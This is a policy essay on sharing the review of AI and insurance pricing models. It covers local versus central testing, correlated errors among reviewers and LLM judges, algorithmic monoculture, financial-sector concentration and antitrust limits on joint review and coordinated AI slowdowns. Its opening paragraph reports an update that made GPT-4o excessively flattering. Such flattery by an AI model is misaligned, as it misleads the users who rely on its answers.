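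A provider can also change the model for everyone at once. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had done well in the company's standard evaluations and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery. Even a reviewer with full access to a model can miss a fault that none of its tests cover.

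### What to test once and what to test locally

In insurance, a fault can depend on the deployer even when the model doesn't change. Many pricing models use scores that vendors calculate from a customer's data. If the vendor can't return a score, the insurer may put the customer in a class called "unknown", with its own price. Michael McKenney, a Pennsylvania regulator, told the November 2025 meeting that NAIC members had seen insurers do this because the vendor's system was down or somebody had mistyped a name. In one filing, the vendor could not provide a score for 45% of the policies. In another, the insurer proposed a rate for an unknown territory that was more than 1,000% higher than the rate for a known one.

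Insurers sometimes assign a factor of 1.00 to customers who have no score, which may not be neutral. Suppose the average factor among all customers is 0.90, and the insurer has raised its base rate to make up for this. A customer with a factor of 1.00 then pays 1.00/0.90, or about 11% more than average, because of a missing score. A central review of the vendor's model could establish how accurate the scores are, but only the insurer knows how often they are missing and what it charges when they are.

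Most properties of a shared model can be divided in a similar way:

| Property | What a central reviewer can test for each version | What the deployer must test |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and design | Sources, methods and known limitations | Whether it is using the reviewed version |
| Accuracy | Results on common tasks, and how much they vary across sites | Results on its own records and outcomes |
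| Treatment of different groups | Results for each group on a shared data set | Results for its own customers at its own cutoffs |
| Missing or mistaken inputs | How far the output moves | How often this happens, and what it does then |
| Resistance to attack | The model with its standard safeguards | The whole product, including its tools and data |
| Effect on people's decisions | Results in a typical workplace | Whether its own staff and customers notice errors |

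The central tests are the more efficient part of this work, and a deployer that uses the model unchanged can reuse many of their results. The tests in the other column matter more as the deployer adds its own instructions, data and tools. A hospital using a foundation model to summarize notes would need to run most of those tests, and rerun many whenever the provider changed the model.

One deployer may not have enough cases for local validation. If a hospital checks 300 medical summaries and finds no dangerous omissions, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, by a standard statistical rule. To bring that limit down to 0.1%, the hospital would have to check about 3,000 summaries without finding an error, which would take a doctor 250 hours at five minutes each. Ten hospitals with similar patients and the same setup could check 300 each and combine the results. But each would still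 have to look at its own results, because the combined rate can hide a problem at one hospital. If one hospital had an error rate of 1% and the other nine made no errors, there would be about three errors among the 3,000 summaries, a combined rate of 0.1%.

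## Whether shared review makes failures spread

Hospitals that pool their test results can still all miss the same fault if they test the model the same way. If they rely on a single central reviewer, its mistakes would affect all of them. Whether this makes shared review dangerous depends on what is concentrated.

### Three kinds of concentration

*Model concentration* means that many deployers use one model, so a fault in the model reaches all of them. *Reviewer concentration* means that many deployers rely on one reviewer, even if they use different models. A reviewer who never tests for discrimination will miss it in every model they review. *Vendor concentration* means that few vendors are left, perhaps because small ones could not afford to comply with the rules. Deployers would then have few alternatives if their vendor failed or raised its prices.

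Pooled review can make it harder for insurers to leave a model they share. It does not create the concentration, since our twenty insurers had already licensed the same pricing model. In its comments, which appear with ACLI's, AHIP proposed that insurers could use vendors on an approved list without further review, while regulators would more closely scrutinize insurers that chose other vendors. Suppose a new vendor offers a slightly more accurate model that nobody has reviewed yet. Switching to it would bring an insurer more work and scrutiny, so most insurers will probably keep the model they have. The new vendor then gets few customers and little evidence from real claims to help it win approval.

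ACLI's own proposal would have a weaker effect. Vendors could register voluntarily, and insurers could simplify their checks on registered vendors but still use others. Review can even make switching easier if the reviewer holds several rival models to the same standard, as California did with its wildfire models.

A list also makes deployers depend on the reviewer's continued approval. AHIP asked what insurers should do if a vendor drops off the list, and how that would affect existing contracts. If a mistaken rejection forced all twenty to replace their pricing model at once, the error would spread just as a mistaken approval would.

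### Twenty deployers and one faulty model

Suppose the twenty insurers' model has a serious fault. If each insurer reviews it alone and has a 30% chance of finding the fault, an average of 14 will stay exposed. A central reviewer with better access might have an 80% chance. That would reduce the average to 4, but all twenty insurers would be exposed in the 20% of cases where the reviewer missed the fault, and none in the rest.

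The twenty separate reviewers could also share their findings, if the law allows it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all twenty miss the fault is 0.7<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.08%. Five such reviewers would all miss it about 17% of the time (0.7<sup>5</sup>), slightly less often than the central reviewer.

The twenty reviewers probably wouldn't be independent, though. They would all read the same documents from the vendor, and many would have similar training and run similar tests. If one of them misses a fault, the others are therefore likely to miss it too. The correlation between reviewers measures this, and it is 0 if one reviewer's failure makes another's no more likely and 1 if they always fail together. The table below keeps each separate reviewer's chance of success at 30% and changes only the correlation and whether they share their findings. The correlated cases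 assume that some faults are harder to find than others, and that the number of reviewers who find a fault follows a beta-binomial distribution.

| Arrangement | Average number exposed | Chance that all twenty are exposed |
|---|---:|---:|
| One central review | 4 | 20% |
| Separate reviews, findings kept private, no correlation | 14 | 0.08% |
| Separate reviews, findings shared, no correlation | 0.02 | 0.08% |
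| Findings shared, correlation of 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.7% |
| Findings shared, correlation of 0.3 | 3.1 | 15% |
| Findings shared, correlation of 0.39 | 4.5 | 22% |

At a correlation of 0.39, twenty reviewers who share everything do slightly worse than the central reviewer and presumably cost much more. Correlation also removes the main advantage of private reviews, which is that at least one insurer nearly always avoids exposure. If findings were kept private at the same correlation, an average of 14 insurers would still be exposed, and the chance that all twenty were exposed would also be 22%.

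Sharing reviewers' reports also spreads false alarms. If each of twenty independent reviewers has a 5% chance of reporting a fault that does not exist, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Somebody would have to check the reports so that insurers didn't stop using a good model because of a false alarm.

The insurers could also keep doing their own reviews alongside a central one. If the central reviewer's misses are independent of theirs, the chance that all twenty stay exposed is 20% of 0.08%, or roughly 1 in 6,000. But an approval may make them less careful, and much of the danger in reviewer concentration comes from deployers dropping their own checks. If each insurer's chance of finding a fault fell from 30% to 5% because it trusted the central reviewer, the chance that all twenty stayed exposed would be about 7%.

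### How often reviewers make the same mistakes

The correlation of 0.39 comes from an experiment in which AI models did the judging. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human readers had chosen. Kohli then used a standard formula to work out how many independent judges the nine were worth:

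effective number of judges = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges would hardly help, because at that correlation the equivalent number can't exceed about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

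All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, or 5.1%. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. The method behind the table above predicts about 4.7% for nine judges with these error rates, so it seems reasonably accurate for a group of that size.

Correlations between pairs of models may understate how often larger groups fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems, or 5.2%, while the pairwise correlations implied only about 2.3%. Chen also proved that pairwise correlations cannot determine this rate, since two groups can have identical correlations but different rates of total failure. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Still, a reviewing scheme that measured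 only how often pairs of reviewers disagreed could badly underestimate how often all of them fail together.

Shared errors remain a problem even as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random guessing among the three wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company agreed on their errors more often. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

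*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading AI judges from different providers, but only 0.07 between a leading judge and one whose weights are public. Adding a weaker reviewer that makes different errors might therefore help more than adding another strong one. Mixing the two kinds did not always give the most accurate majority vote, but this matters less in a search for faults, because only one reviewer is needed to demonstrate a fault to the others.

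Results vary with the task and the models. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.12 across 62 tasks, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different small models, so thirty estimates are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. The paper notes that errors in the answer key could contribute to such a figure. If the key is wrong, every model that gets the question right will appear to make the same mistake.

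People's errors seem to be less correlated than AI models' errors, at least in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. If human reviewers of pricing models fell in that range, the table implies that twenty who shared their findings would all miss the fault between 2.7% and 15% of the time, less often than the central reviewer would. Actuaries have much more training in common than a crowd of forecasters, so their correlation could be higher. It would probably rise further if they all used the same AI assistant to examine the pricing model.

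Insurers are less likely to all miss the same error if they look at different evidence. Twenty reviews of the vendor's documents will tend to repeat one another, but each insurer has its own claims. An insurer in Florida may notice an error in hail or wind losses that would never appear in the claims of an insurer in Oregon. This is another reason for insurers to keep validating models locally after a central review.

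### When everyone uses the same good model

Even an accurate model might do harm if everyone uses it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed how this can happen in a simple model of hiring. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates, and they choose in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

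If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm to hire has to take the algorithm's second choice. If each uses its own evaluator instead, the second firm can hire its evaluator's favorite whenever the two evaluators have different favorites, and that candidate will on average be better than the second choice on a single list. An algorithm much more accurate than the evaluators would make up for the loss of this option, but one that is only somewhat more accurate may not.

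Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither used it. This can happen without either firm making a mistake or the algorithm malfunctioning. The twenty insurers could face a similar problem with reviewers. Each would sensibly prefer a central reviewer with an 80% chance of success to its own reviewer with a 30% chance, even if all twenty would be safer sharing independent reviews.

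Research on monoculture has also looked at the people whom the models judge. *Picking on the Same Person*, a 2022 paper by Bommasani and colleagues, studied whether decision-makers who share components, such as training data or a model, reject the same individuals. Kim and colleagues later measured this in a simulation with real résumés and job descriptions, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If twenty firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants (0.75<sup>20</sup>) would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms had used one model for the same job, 75% would have got none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not every rejection was an error.

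In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think this worry is overstated, though Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be out of work whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety, so sharing an algorithm only changes which ten. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove in one algorithm than in the combined effects of many, which counts in favor of central review.

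Their argument about jobs works less well for insurance. An employer with a vacancy eventually has to hire somebody, but an insurer does not have to cover a fixed number of houses and can refuse every house above a certain level of risk. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every firm uses the same fixed cutoff, a person is more likely to be accepted somewhere when the firms use different algorithms. If the twenty insurers' shared model wrongly rates a house as a severe fire risk, and they all have similar cutoffs, all of them could refuse its owner.

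The loss in overall accuracy may also be modest. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* reports that when firms can choose between shared and independent sources of information, the best possible result is at most twice as good as what the market produces, and the gap is usually much smaller. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no serious risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models.

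Hedden and Raghavan's simulations suggest a way to get most of the benefits of both arrangements. They gave each of 1,000 candidates a true value that firms could only estimate roughly. Firms hired better people when each had its own estimate than when all shared one, but they did best when they shared the average of all the firms' independent estimates. A central reviewer could do something similar by having several teams examine a model separately and comparing their findings only after all had reported. That would cost more than using one team, and Hedden and Raghavan doubt that combining many independent sources is always practical.

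They take more seriously the objection that people who rely on the same information may all give up on a good option after a few bad results. Suppose the shared pricing model overestimates fire losses for a new type of roof. All twenty insurers charge too much for those houses and insure few of them, so they get little claims data that could correct the model. An insurer with a different model might have insured some and discovered the error.

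### Supervising suppliers that many firms depend on

Financial regulators have begun to worry about model concentration, although the evidence is still limited. The Financial Stability Board coordinates national financial authorities. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) cites British surveys in which financial firms named their AI suppliers. The top three model providers made up 44% of those named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. A third of the firms' AI uses came from outside suppliers, up from 17%, but the firms rated only about 16% of these as highly material to their business.

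Counting vendors can understate how much institutions depend on the same model. The FSB divides the generative AI supply chain into chips, cloud services, training data, foundation models and applications. Twenty insurers might buy claims software from ten vendors and think they are well diversified, even though all ten vendors built their products on the same foundation model. The FSB therefore suggests that authorities count how many institutions use each widely used model. It also suggests tracking how easily institutions could replace an AI service, which few authorities appear to have studied in depth.

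The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned in April 2025 that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge certain risks. In October 2025, members of a group that the Bank runs with industry said that similar models could produce correlated errors even if they came from different vendors (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2025). According to a Bank summary of the meeting, members also listed disruption from model updates among the risks and saw a need for third-party assurance and minimum standards. Outside assurance could catch faults in a widely used model, but it would add reviewer concentration if most firms relied on the same assurer.

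By April 2026 the Bank of England did not think advanced AI yet threatened the whole financial system. But Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, told a parliamentary committee that the risks were likely to increase, perhaps rapidly (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). In June the Artificial Intelligence Consortium discussed a small survey that found concentration in AI models and computing power, with limited alternatives (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). In August Andrew Bailey, who heads both the Bank and the FSB, wrote to the G20's finance ministers about the risks of frontier AI, especially cyberattacks, and asked financial institutions to ensure that their critical suppliers were resilient (FSB, 2026).

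Britain can now supervise some of those suppliers directly. After consulting the company and the financial regulators, the Treasury designates a company as a *critical third party* if a failure of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The first four designations, of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on July 13, 2026, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Regulators can demand information from these companies, assess their resilience and make binding rules for their services to finance. The companies must also test their own resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, Tech Monitor reports. Banks and insurers remain responsible for managing risks from their suppliers.

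In October 2025 a major cloud outage affected many financial firms at once, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The parliamentary committee had wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI providers and cloud companies as critical third parties by the end of 2026. Breeden replied that an AI provider could be designated if the failure of its services would threaten financial stability. No company that mainly develops AI models was among the first four companies designated.

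European supervisors have likewise designated Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others as critical under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, and will assess whether these companies can keep their services to financial firms running, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*.

Both systems mostly address the danger that a service will stop. But a faulty pricing model can run without interruption and give twenty insurers the same wrong number. A supervisor that checked only the supplier's backups and security would have no reason to notice the fault. Someone would have to compare the model's predictions with claims to catch it.

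### Registration costs and small vendors

The American InsurTech Council warned that registration under the NAIC's December 2025 draft would impose fixed costs that large vendors could easily absorb and small ones could not, "guaranteeing market consolidation". It predicted that some start-ups would leave the insurance market and that the survivors would become "too big to fail". The council's supporters include more than 120 start-ups and technology developers, so it is well placed to know their costs but also has an interest in opposing them. Its letter gives no figures for the costs or for how many vendors would leave.

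Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on small vendors, but how much this matters depends on the amount. If registration cost $100,000 a year, it would take 10% of the revenue of a vendor with $1 million in sales but only 0.1% of the revenue of one with $100 million. At $5,000, it would take 0.5% of the smaller vendor's revenue, and few would leave the market over that. But if fifty states each charged $5,000, the total would be $250,000, or a quarter of the small vendor's revenue. The council's argument is therefore much stronger against fifty separate registrations than against a single shared one. A shared registration might even help small vendors, who may otherwise have to answer similar questions from every insurer they hope to sell to.

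Evidence from comparable schemes is thin. FedRAMP's slow authorization process and the frequent need to find a sponsoring agency must have been harder on small cloud suppliers with few government contacts. This fits the council's argument but does not show how many suppliers gave up. In Florida, at least four companies have won acceptance for their hurricane models despite a demanding review. Such models are expensive to build anyway, so it is hard to know whether the review has kept others out. ZestyAI's many state licenses show that a specialist vendor can bear the cost of review, but vendors that could not are less likely to still be in the market to report it.

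The regulators replied that they had tried to keep the burden proportionate. According to the NAIC minutes of the February 2026 meeting, working group chair Jason Lapham of Colorado said the group had chosen registration so that vendors would not need a full license in every state. States would also not have to collect every model and data set. Vice chair Nicole Crockett of Florida said the group did not intend to disturb the market and would consider the comments. The later switch to voluntary registration addresses much of the council's complaint, although registration could become compulsory in practice if large insurers refused to buy from unregistered vendors.

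The council also proposed exemptions that would have quite different effects on concentration. One would cover vendors that serve only a few insurers, perhaps five to ten. This seems sensible, since a fault in such a vendor's model would reach few companies. Another would cover vendors that serve several industries and get less than 25% of their business from insurance. That would help some small firms, but it would probably also exempt OpenAI and Google, and a fault in their models could reach far more insurers than a fault in any start-up's.

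## When shared review becomes unlawful coordination

Competing insurers can catch more of a model's faults by sharing findings, but a meeting about whether the model underestimates hail losses could easily become one about how much to charge for hail coverage. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main federal antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Insurers, regulators and courts have argued for most of a century about which of insurers' joint activities the Act should cover.

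### From rating cartels to ISO

In the early and middle twentieth century, insurers set many of their prices together. Thompson described cartels that ran "stamping offices" to enforce the agreed rates, rules and policy forms. Many states encouraged joint pricing, because an insurer that cut its prices too far could fail and leave claims unpaid. Federal law did not interfere. As GAO's *Legal Principles Defining the Scope of the Federal Antitrust Exemption for Insurance* (2005) explains, the Supreme Court had decided in 1868 that an insurance contract was not an article of commerce, so people assumed that only the states could regulate the industry.

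That assumption ended in 1944 with *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association*. The association's nearly 200 members sold about 90% of the fire insurance in six southern states, and federal prosecutors accused them of fixing premiums and agents' commissions. Members allegedly enforced the scheme by denying reinsurance to nonmembers and threatening to boycott their customers. The Supreme Court held that insurance was interstate commerce, which opened joint pricing to challenge under the Sherman Act.

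Congress responded the next year with the McCarran-Ferguson Act. The act left the regulation of insurance to the states and exempted joint activity from federal antitrust law if it is part of the "business of insurance", is regulated by state law, and does not involve boycott, coercion or intimidation.

Courts have since narrowed the first condition. They ask whether the activity spreads policyholders' risk, whether it is integral to the relationship between insurer and customer, and whether it involves only companies in the insurance industry. Cooperative ratemaking usually meets the condition, but insurers' arrangements with outside suppliers, such as auto repair shops, usually do not.

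One of the cases, *Union Labor Life Insurance Co. v. Pireno* (1982), is fairly close to model review. An insurer had asked a committee of chiropractors to judge whether other chiropractors' treatments and charges were reasonable, and the Supreme Court held that this was not the business of insurance. If our twenty insurers jointly hired an outside laboratory to test a pricing model, they could argue that the work was part of ratemaking, but an opponent would cite *Pireno*. The insurers' argument would be weaker still for a model that handles claims or marketing.

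The Supreme Court considered the boycott condition in *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993). ISO's standard liability policy for businesses covered harm that occurred during the policy period, even if the claim arrived decades later. Nineteen states and many private plaintiffs alleged that four large insurers wanted narrower terms and got reinsurers in the United States and London to pressure ISO. The Court held that jointly refusing to reinsure a policy until its terms change is not in itself a boycott. In GAO's summary of the test, it becomes one when the parties refuse unrelated business to force the change. Some reinsurers had allegedly threatened to do this, so the case could continue, and it settled in 1994.

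ISO had told insurers since its founding in 1971 that they did not have to follow its rates, and in 1989 it stopped producing rates. In 1994 it ended insurers' control of the organization and their power to decide which loss costs, rules and forms it would issue. It became an independent, for-profit company in 1997. By 2006, when Thompson testified, insurers could elect only three of its eleven directors.

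Insurers still attended ISO's user panels, but they could not discuss any company's plans, the level of its rates or losses, or what ISO's loss costs should be. ISO's lawyers attended every panel meeting. Its bylaws also said that insurers could take part without using anything ISO produced. Thompson was describing his own company's compliance and offered no outside evidence of how well the rules worked, but the rules are specific enough for a group of AI deployers to copy.

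### Past claims and future costs

In 2005, GAO asked legal experts which of these joint activities would be lawful without the exemption. They thought that pooling data on past claims and estimating how much open claims would grow might well be lawful. Neither activity fixes a price, and both could make the market more competitive. The experts were more worried about trending, in which one organization projects every insurer's future costs.

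In the earlier home-insurance example, the $181 per house after loss development describes policies that insurers have already sold. The $200 loss cost also depends on ISO's judgment about trend, so every insurer that adopts the $200 adopts that judgment. For insurer A, the $200 makes up 65% of the final $308 rate. GAO noted in its briefing that joint trending determines a significant part of the price and, though only advisory, sends a strong pricing signal. Many of the experts thought the risk of collusion outweighed the gain in efficiency, but some thought trending helped competition. Courts had not settled the question, because they generally stop their analysis once they find the exemption applies.

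Congress later drew a similar line for health insurance. The Competitive Health Insurance Reform Act, which became law in January 2021, removed most of the exemption for health insurers but kept it for collecting and distributing historical loss data, calculating loss development factors, and developing standard policy forms that nobody has to use. Other joint actuarial work is protected only if it does not restrain trade. If the $200 were a health insurer's loss cost, the steps up to $181 would be fairly safe, but the last $19 could be challenged. Home and car insurers kept the full exemption.

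Supporters of the exemption argue that insurance is unusual because insurers must set prices before they know their costs. A manufacturer has paid most of its costs by the time it sets a price, whereas an insurer may not learn what a policy cost until years after it ends. Thompson warned that repeal would create legal uncertainty and discourage insurers from using even lawful material. Some state regulators told GAO that insurers without good information tend to charge too little, which can lead to expensive failures.

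Thompson also cited academic work. In the late 1980s, Scott Harrington found no evidence that advisory rates had increased prices or profits, and in the early 1990s, Patricia Danzon wrote that loss costs increased competition. ISO selected these studies to support its case. The exemption was in force throughout the period, so the studies could not show how the market would work without it.

J. Robert Hunter, then the insurance director of the Consumer Federation of America, argued for repeal at the same Senate hearing. Hunter mainly objected that advisory organizations still gave competitors joint guidance on most of the price, which would be illegal in almost any other industry. Some of GAO's experts agreed that insurance was not so different from other industries, since banks also face uncertain future costs and have no such immunity.

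Uncertainty is a good reason to pool data, but it doesn't obviously justify having only one forecast. Several consulting firms could each make a forecast from the same pooled claims, and insurers could choose among them. Lawrence Sullivan replied, as described earlier, that separate forecasting would cost small insurers too much. The best natural test of that claim was inconclusive. California and New Jersey banned joint trending in some lines of insurance for periods in the late 1980s and 1990s, but state officials told GAO that too many other things had affected the market at the time.

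### State supervision as a separate defense

The *state action doctrine* can protect anticompetitive conduct even in industries without a statutory exemption. It applies only if the state has a clearly articulated policy of replacing competition with regulation and actively supervises the private companies involved. The supervision requirement is much stricter than its counterpart in McCarran-Ferguson. State officials must have the power to review the conduct and must use that power, whereas the McCarran-Ferguson exemption, according to GAO's legal opinion, does not depend on how good a state's regulation is or whether the state enforces it effectively.

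Title insurers lost a case on this point in *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance Co.* (1992). They had set fees for title searches through joint rating bureaus, which filed the fees with state regulators. The fees took effect unless regulators rejected them within a set time. Officials had checked some filings only for arithmetic and others not at all, and the Supreme Court held that this was not active supervision.

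Iowa's waiting period for loss costs works in much the same way. If the commissioner lets the thirty days run out without looking at the $200 loss cost, McCarran-Ferguson could still protect it, but the state action doctrine probably would not. The case for protection would be much stronger if an analyst questioned the 5% trend and the commissioner then approved it. Another difficulty, according to GAO's briefing, is that insurers that set their own final rates may not look like companies whose competition the state has replaced.

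Central reviews of AI models would vary in the same way. Florida's hurricane commission itself decides which models insurers can use to set rates, so an insurer that avoids a rejected model is following state law. The registry in the NAIC's July 2026 draft would not approve or reject models, and could hardly supervise an agreement among insurers to avoid one. A private body that tested foundation models without state involvement would not be protected by the doctrine.

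Competitors are freer to ask a government for rules than to make rules among themselves. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects joint petitions to the government, so trade associations can jointly lobby the NAIC for or against a registry.

### How antitrust law applies to AI companies

AI developers and most deployers have no equivalent of the McCarran-Ferguson antitrust exemption, so a court would first decide which of two tests applies to their agreement. Some agreements, including price fixing and dividing up customers, are illegal *per se*, meaning courts condemn them without considering their purpose or effects. Courts judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Under the rule of reason, the members of a reviewing group could defend their agreement by showing that their tests were accurate and helped buyers, a defense the per se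 rule doesn't allow.

Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, applied these rules to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that combines review with an automatic penalty. Under the proposal, evaluators would test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it, and other developers would hear about the failure and pause work on similar models. Work would resume once the danger was under control.

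Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the legal risk depends on how the labs commit themselves. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. If the labs formally agree to pause together, a court could treat this as a restriction on output, which is normally illegal per se. A middle option is for each lab to sign a separate contract with the same auditor. Felstead finds this easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still reduce another's output. To prove an agreement, a plaintiff would use the same commitments, notices and penalties that would make a pause work.

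Good intentions may not make coordination lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was harmful. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from them. A company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, damages of three times the actual loss, and lawsuits by states, which do not have to follow federal enforcement policy.

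On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown, and leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to any company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking Congress for an exemption. Public support for a rival's essay seems to be weak evidence of a binding deal, but the speed of the lawsuit suggests that companies have some reason to be nervous about discussing safety together.

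### Missing guidelines and proposed safe harbors

Companies used to have more official guidance. In 2000 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published guidelines on collaboration among competitors. They included what the law firm Pillsbury describes as "antitrust safety zones" to make enforcement more predictable. The general safety zone covered groups whose members together held no more than 20% of the affected market, unless their agreement was illegal per se. Twenty insurers with 1% each would just have qualified, but the leading AI developers' combined share would plainly have been over the limit.

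The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. According to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, they said the document no longer gave reliable guidance on modern markets. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later its chairman, voted against the withdrawal. On February 23, 2026, the agencies opened an inquiry into what should replace the guidelines. The FTC asked for comments on subjects including algorithmic pricing and data sharing. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, urged the agencies to address these topics, as well as AI, without writing rules so detailed that they discourage useful collaboration.

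The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). No replacement appears to have come out since, and in November antitrust experts were still asking for guidance on AI safety work.

Several people have proposed a safe harbor, a rule that protects specified conduct from liability if certain conditions are met. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust enforcement may deter AI labs from testing models together and sharing information, even when this would clearly be beneficial. He later proposed in Lawfare that safe harbors be created through legislation and regulation. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.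 He acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" and wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

The idea of an antitrust exemption has met with strong opposition. Ferguson said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption were seeking barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a hearing that he would never agree to such an exemption, because the companies could use it to collude. *How to Govern the Pacing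 of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

Others doubt that AI companies need an exemption for most safety work. Huamani reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company did not have to wait for one. Miller also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

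The experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that if agencies accepted safety as a justification for reducing competition, they would soon have to consider many other social goals. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not name the respondents or count their answers, so the survey is more useful for its arguments than for estimating how many experts hold each view.

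Several of these experts favored *business review letters*. A group describes its plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The advantage for a pooled review is that the letter would address a particular set of rules instead of AI safety in general. But a letter does not stop a state or a private plaintiff from suing, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit.

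If Congress wanted a narrow exemption, it could model it on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law, which had an expiry date, let competing companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. It expressly did not permit price fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of prices or future competitive plans. A similar law for AI could protect the sharing of test results but not decisions about releases. Ferguson's objection would then be weaker, because sharing information about a model's faults does not in itself keep new companies out of the market.

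### RealPage and the shared pricing model

The antitrust risk is greatest when a shared model helps competitors set prices. In August 2024 the Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage current, nonpublic information about their rents and vacancies, which the software used to recommend prices to all of them. Some features allegedly encouraged landlords to accept the recommendations automatically. RealPage denied wrongdoing and said landlords were free to ignore its advice.

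Under the government's theory, landlords could align their rents without meeting. A landlord who expects nearby competitors to follow the same system can raise the rent with less fear of losing tenants to them. The software might predict market rents accurately, so a reviewer who tested only its accuracy could miss the problem.

Courts disagree on how to treat such software. In December 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee let tenants' claims against RealPage and many landlords proceed, but under the rule of reason. A year later a federal judge in Seattle held that the per se rule applied to similar claims about software from Yardi, a RealPage competitor.

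Companies do not become liable just by buying the same software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled against guests who sued over Las Vegas hotels licensing the same pricing software. The hotels did not have to follow its recommendations, and the guests did not allege that it shared one hotel's confidential information with another. So the twenty insurers in our example are not conspirators merely because they chose the same vendor.

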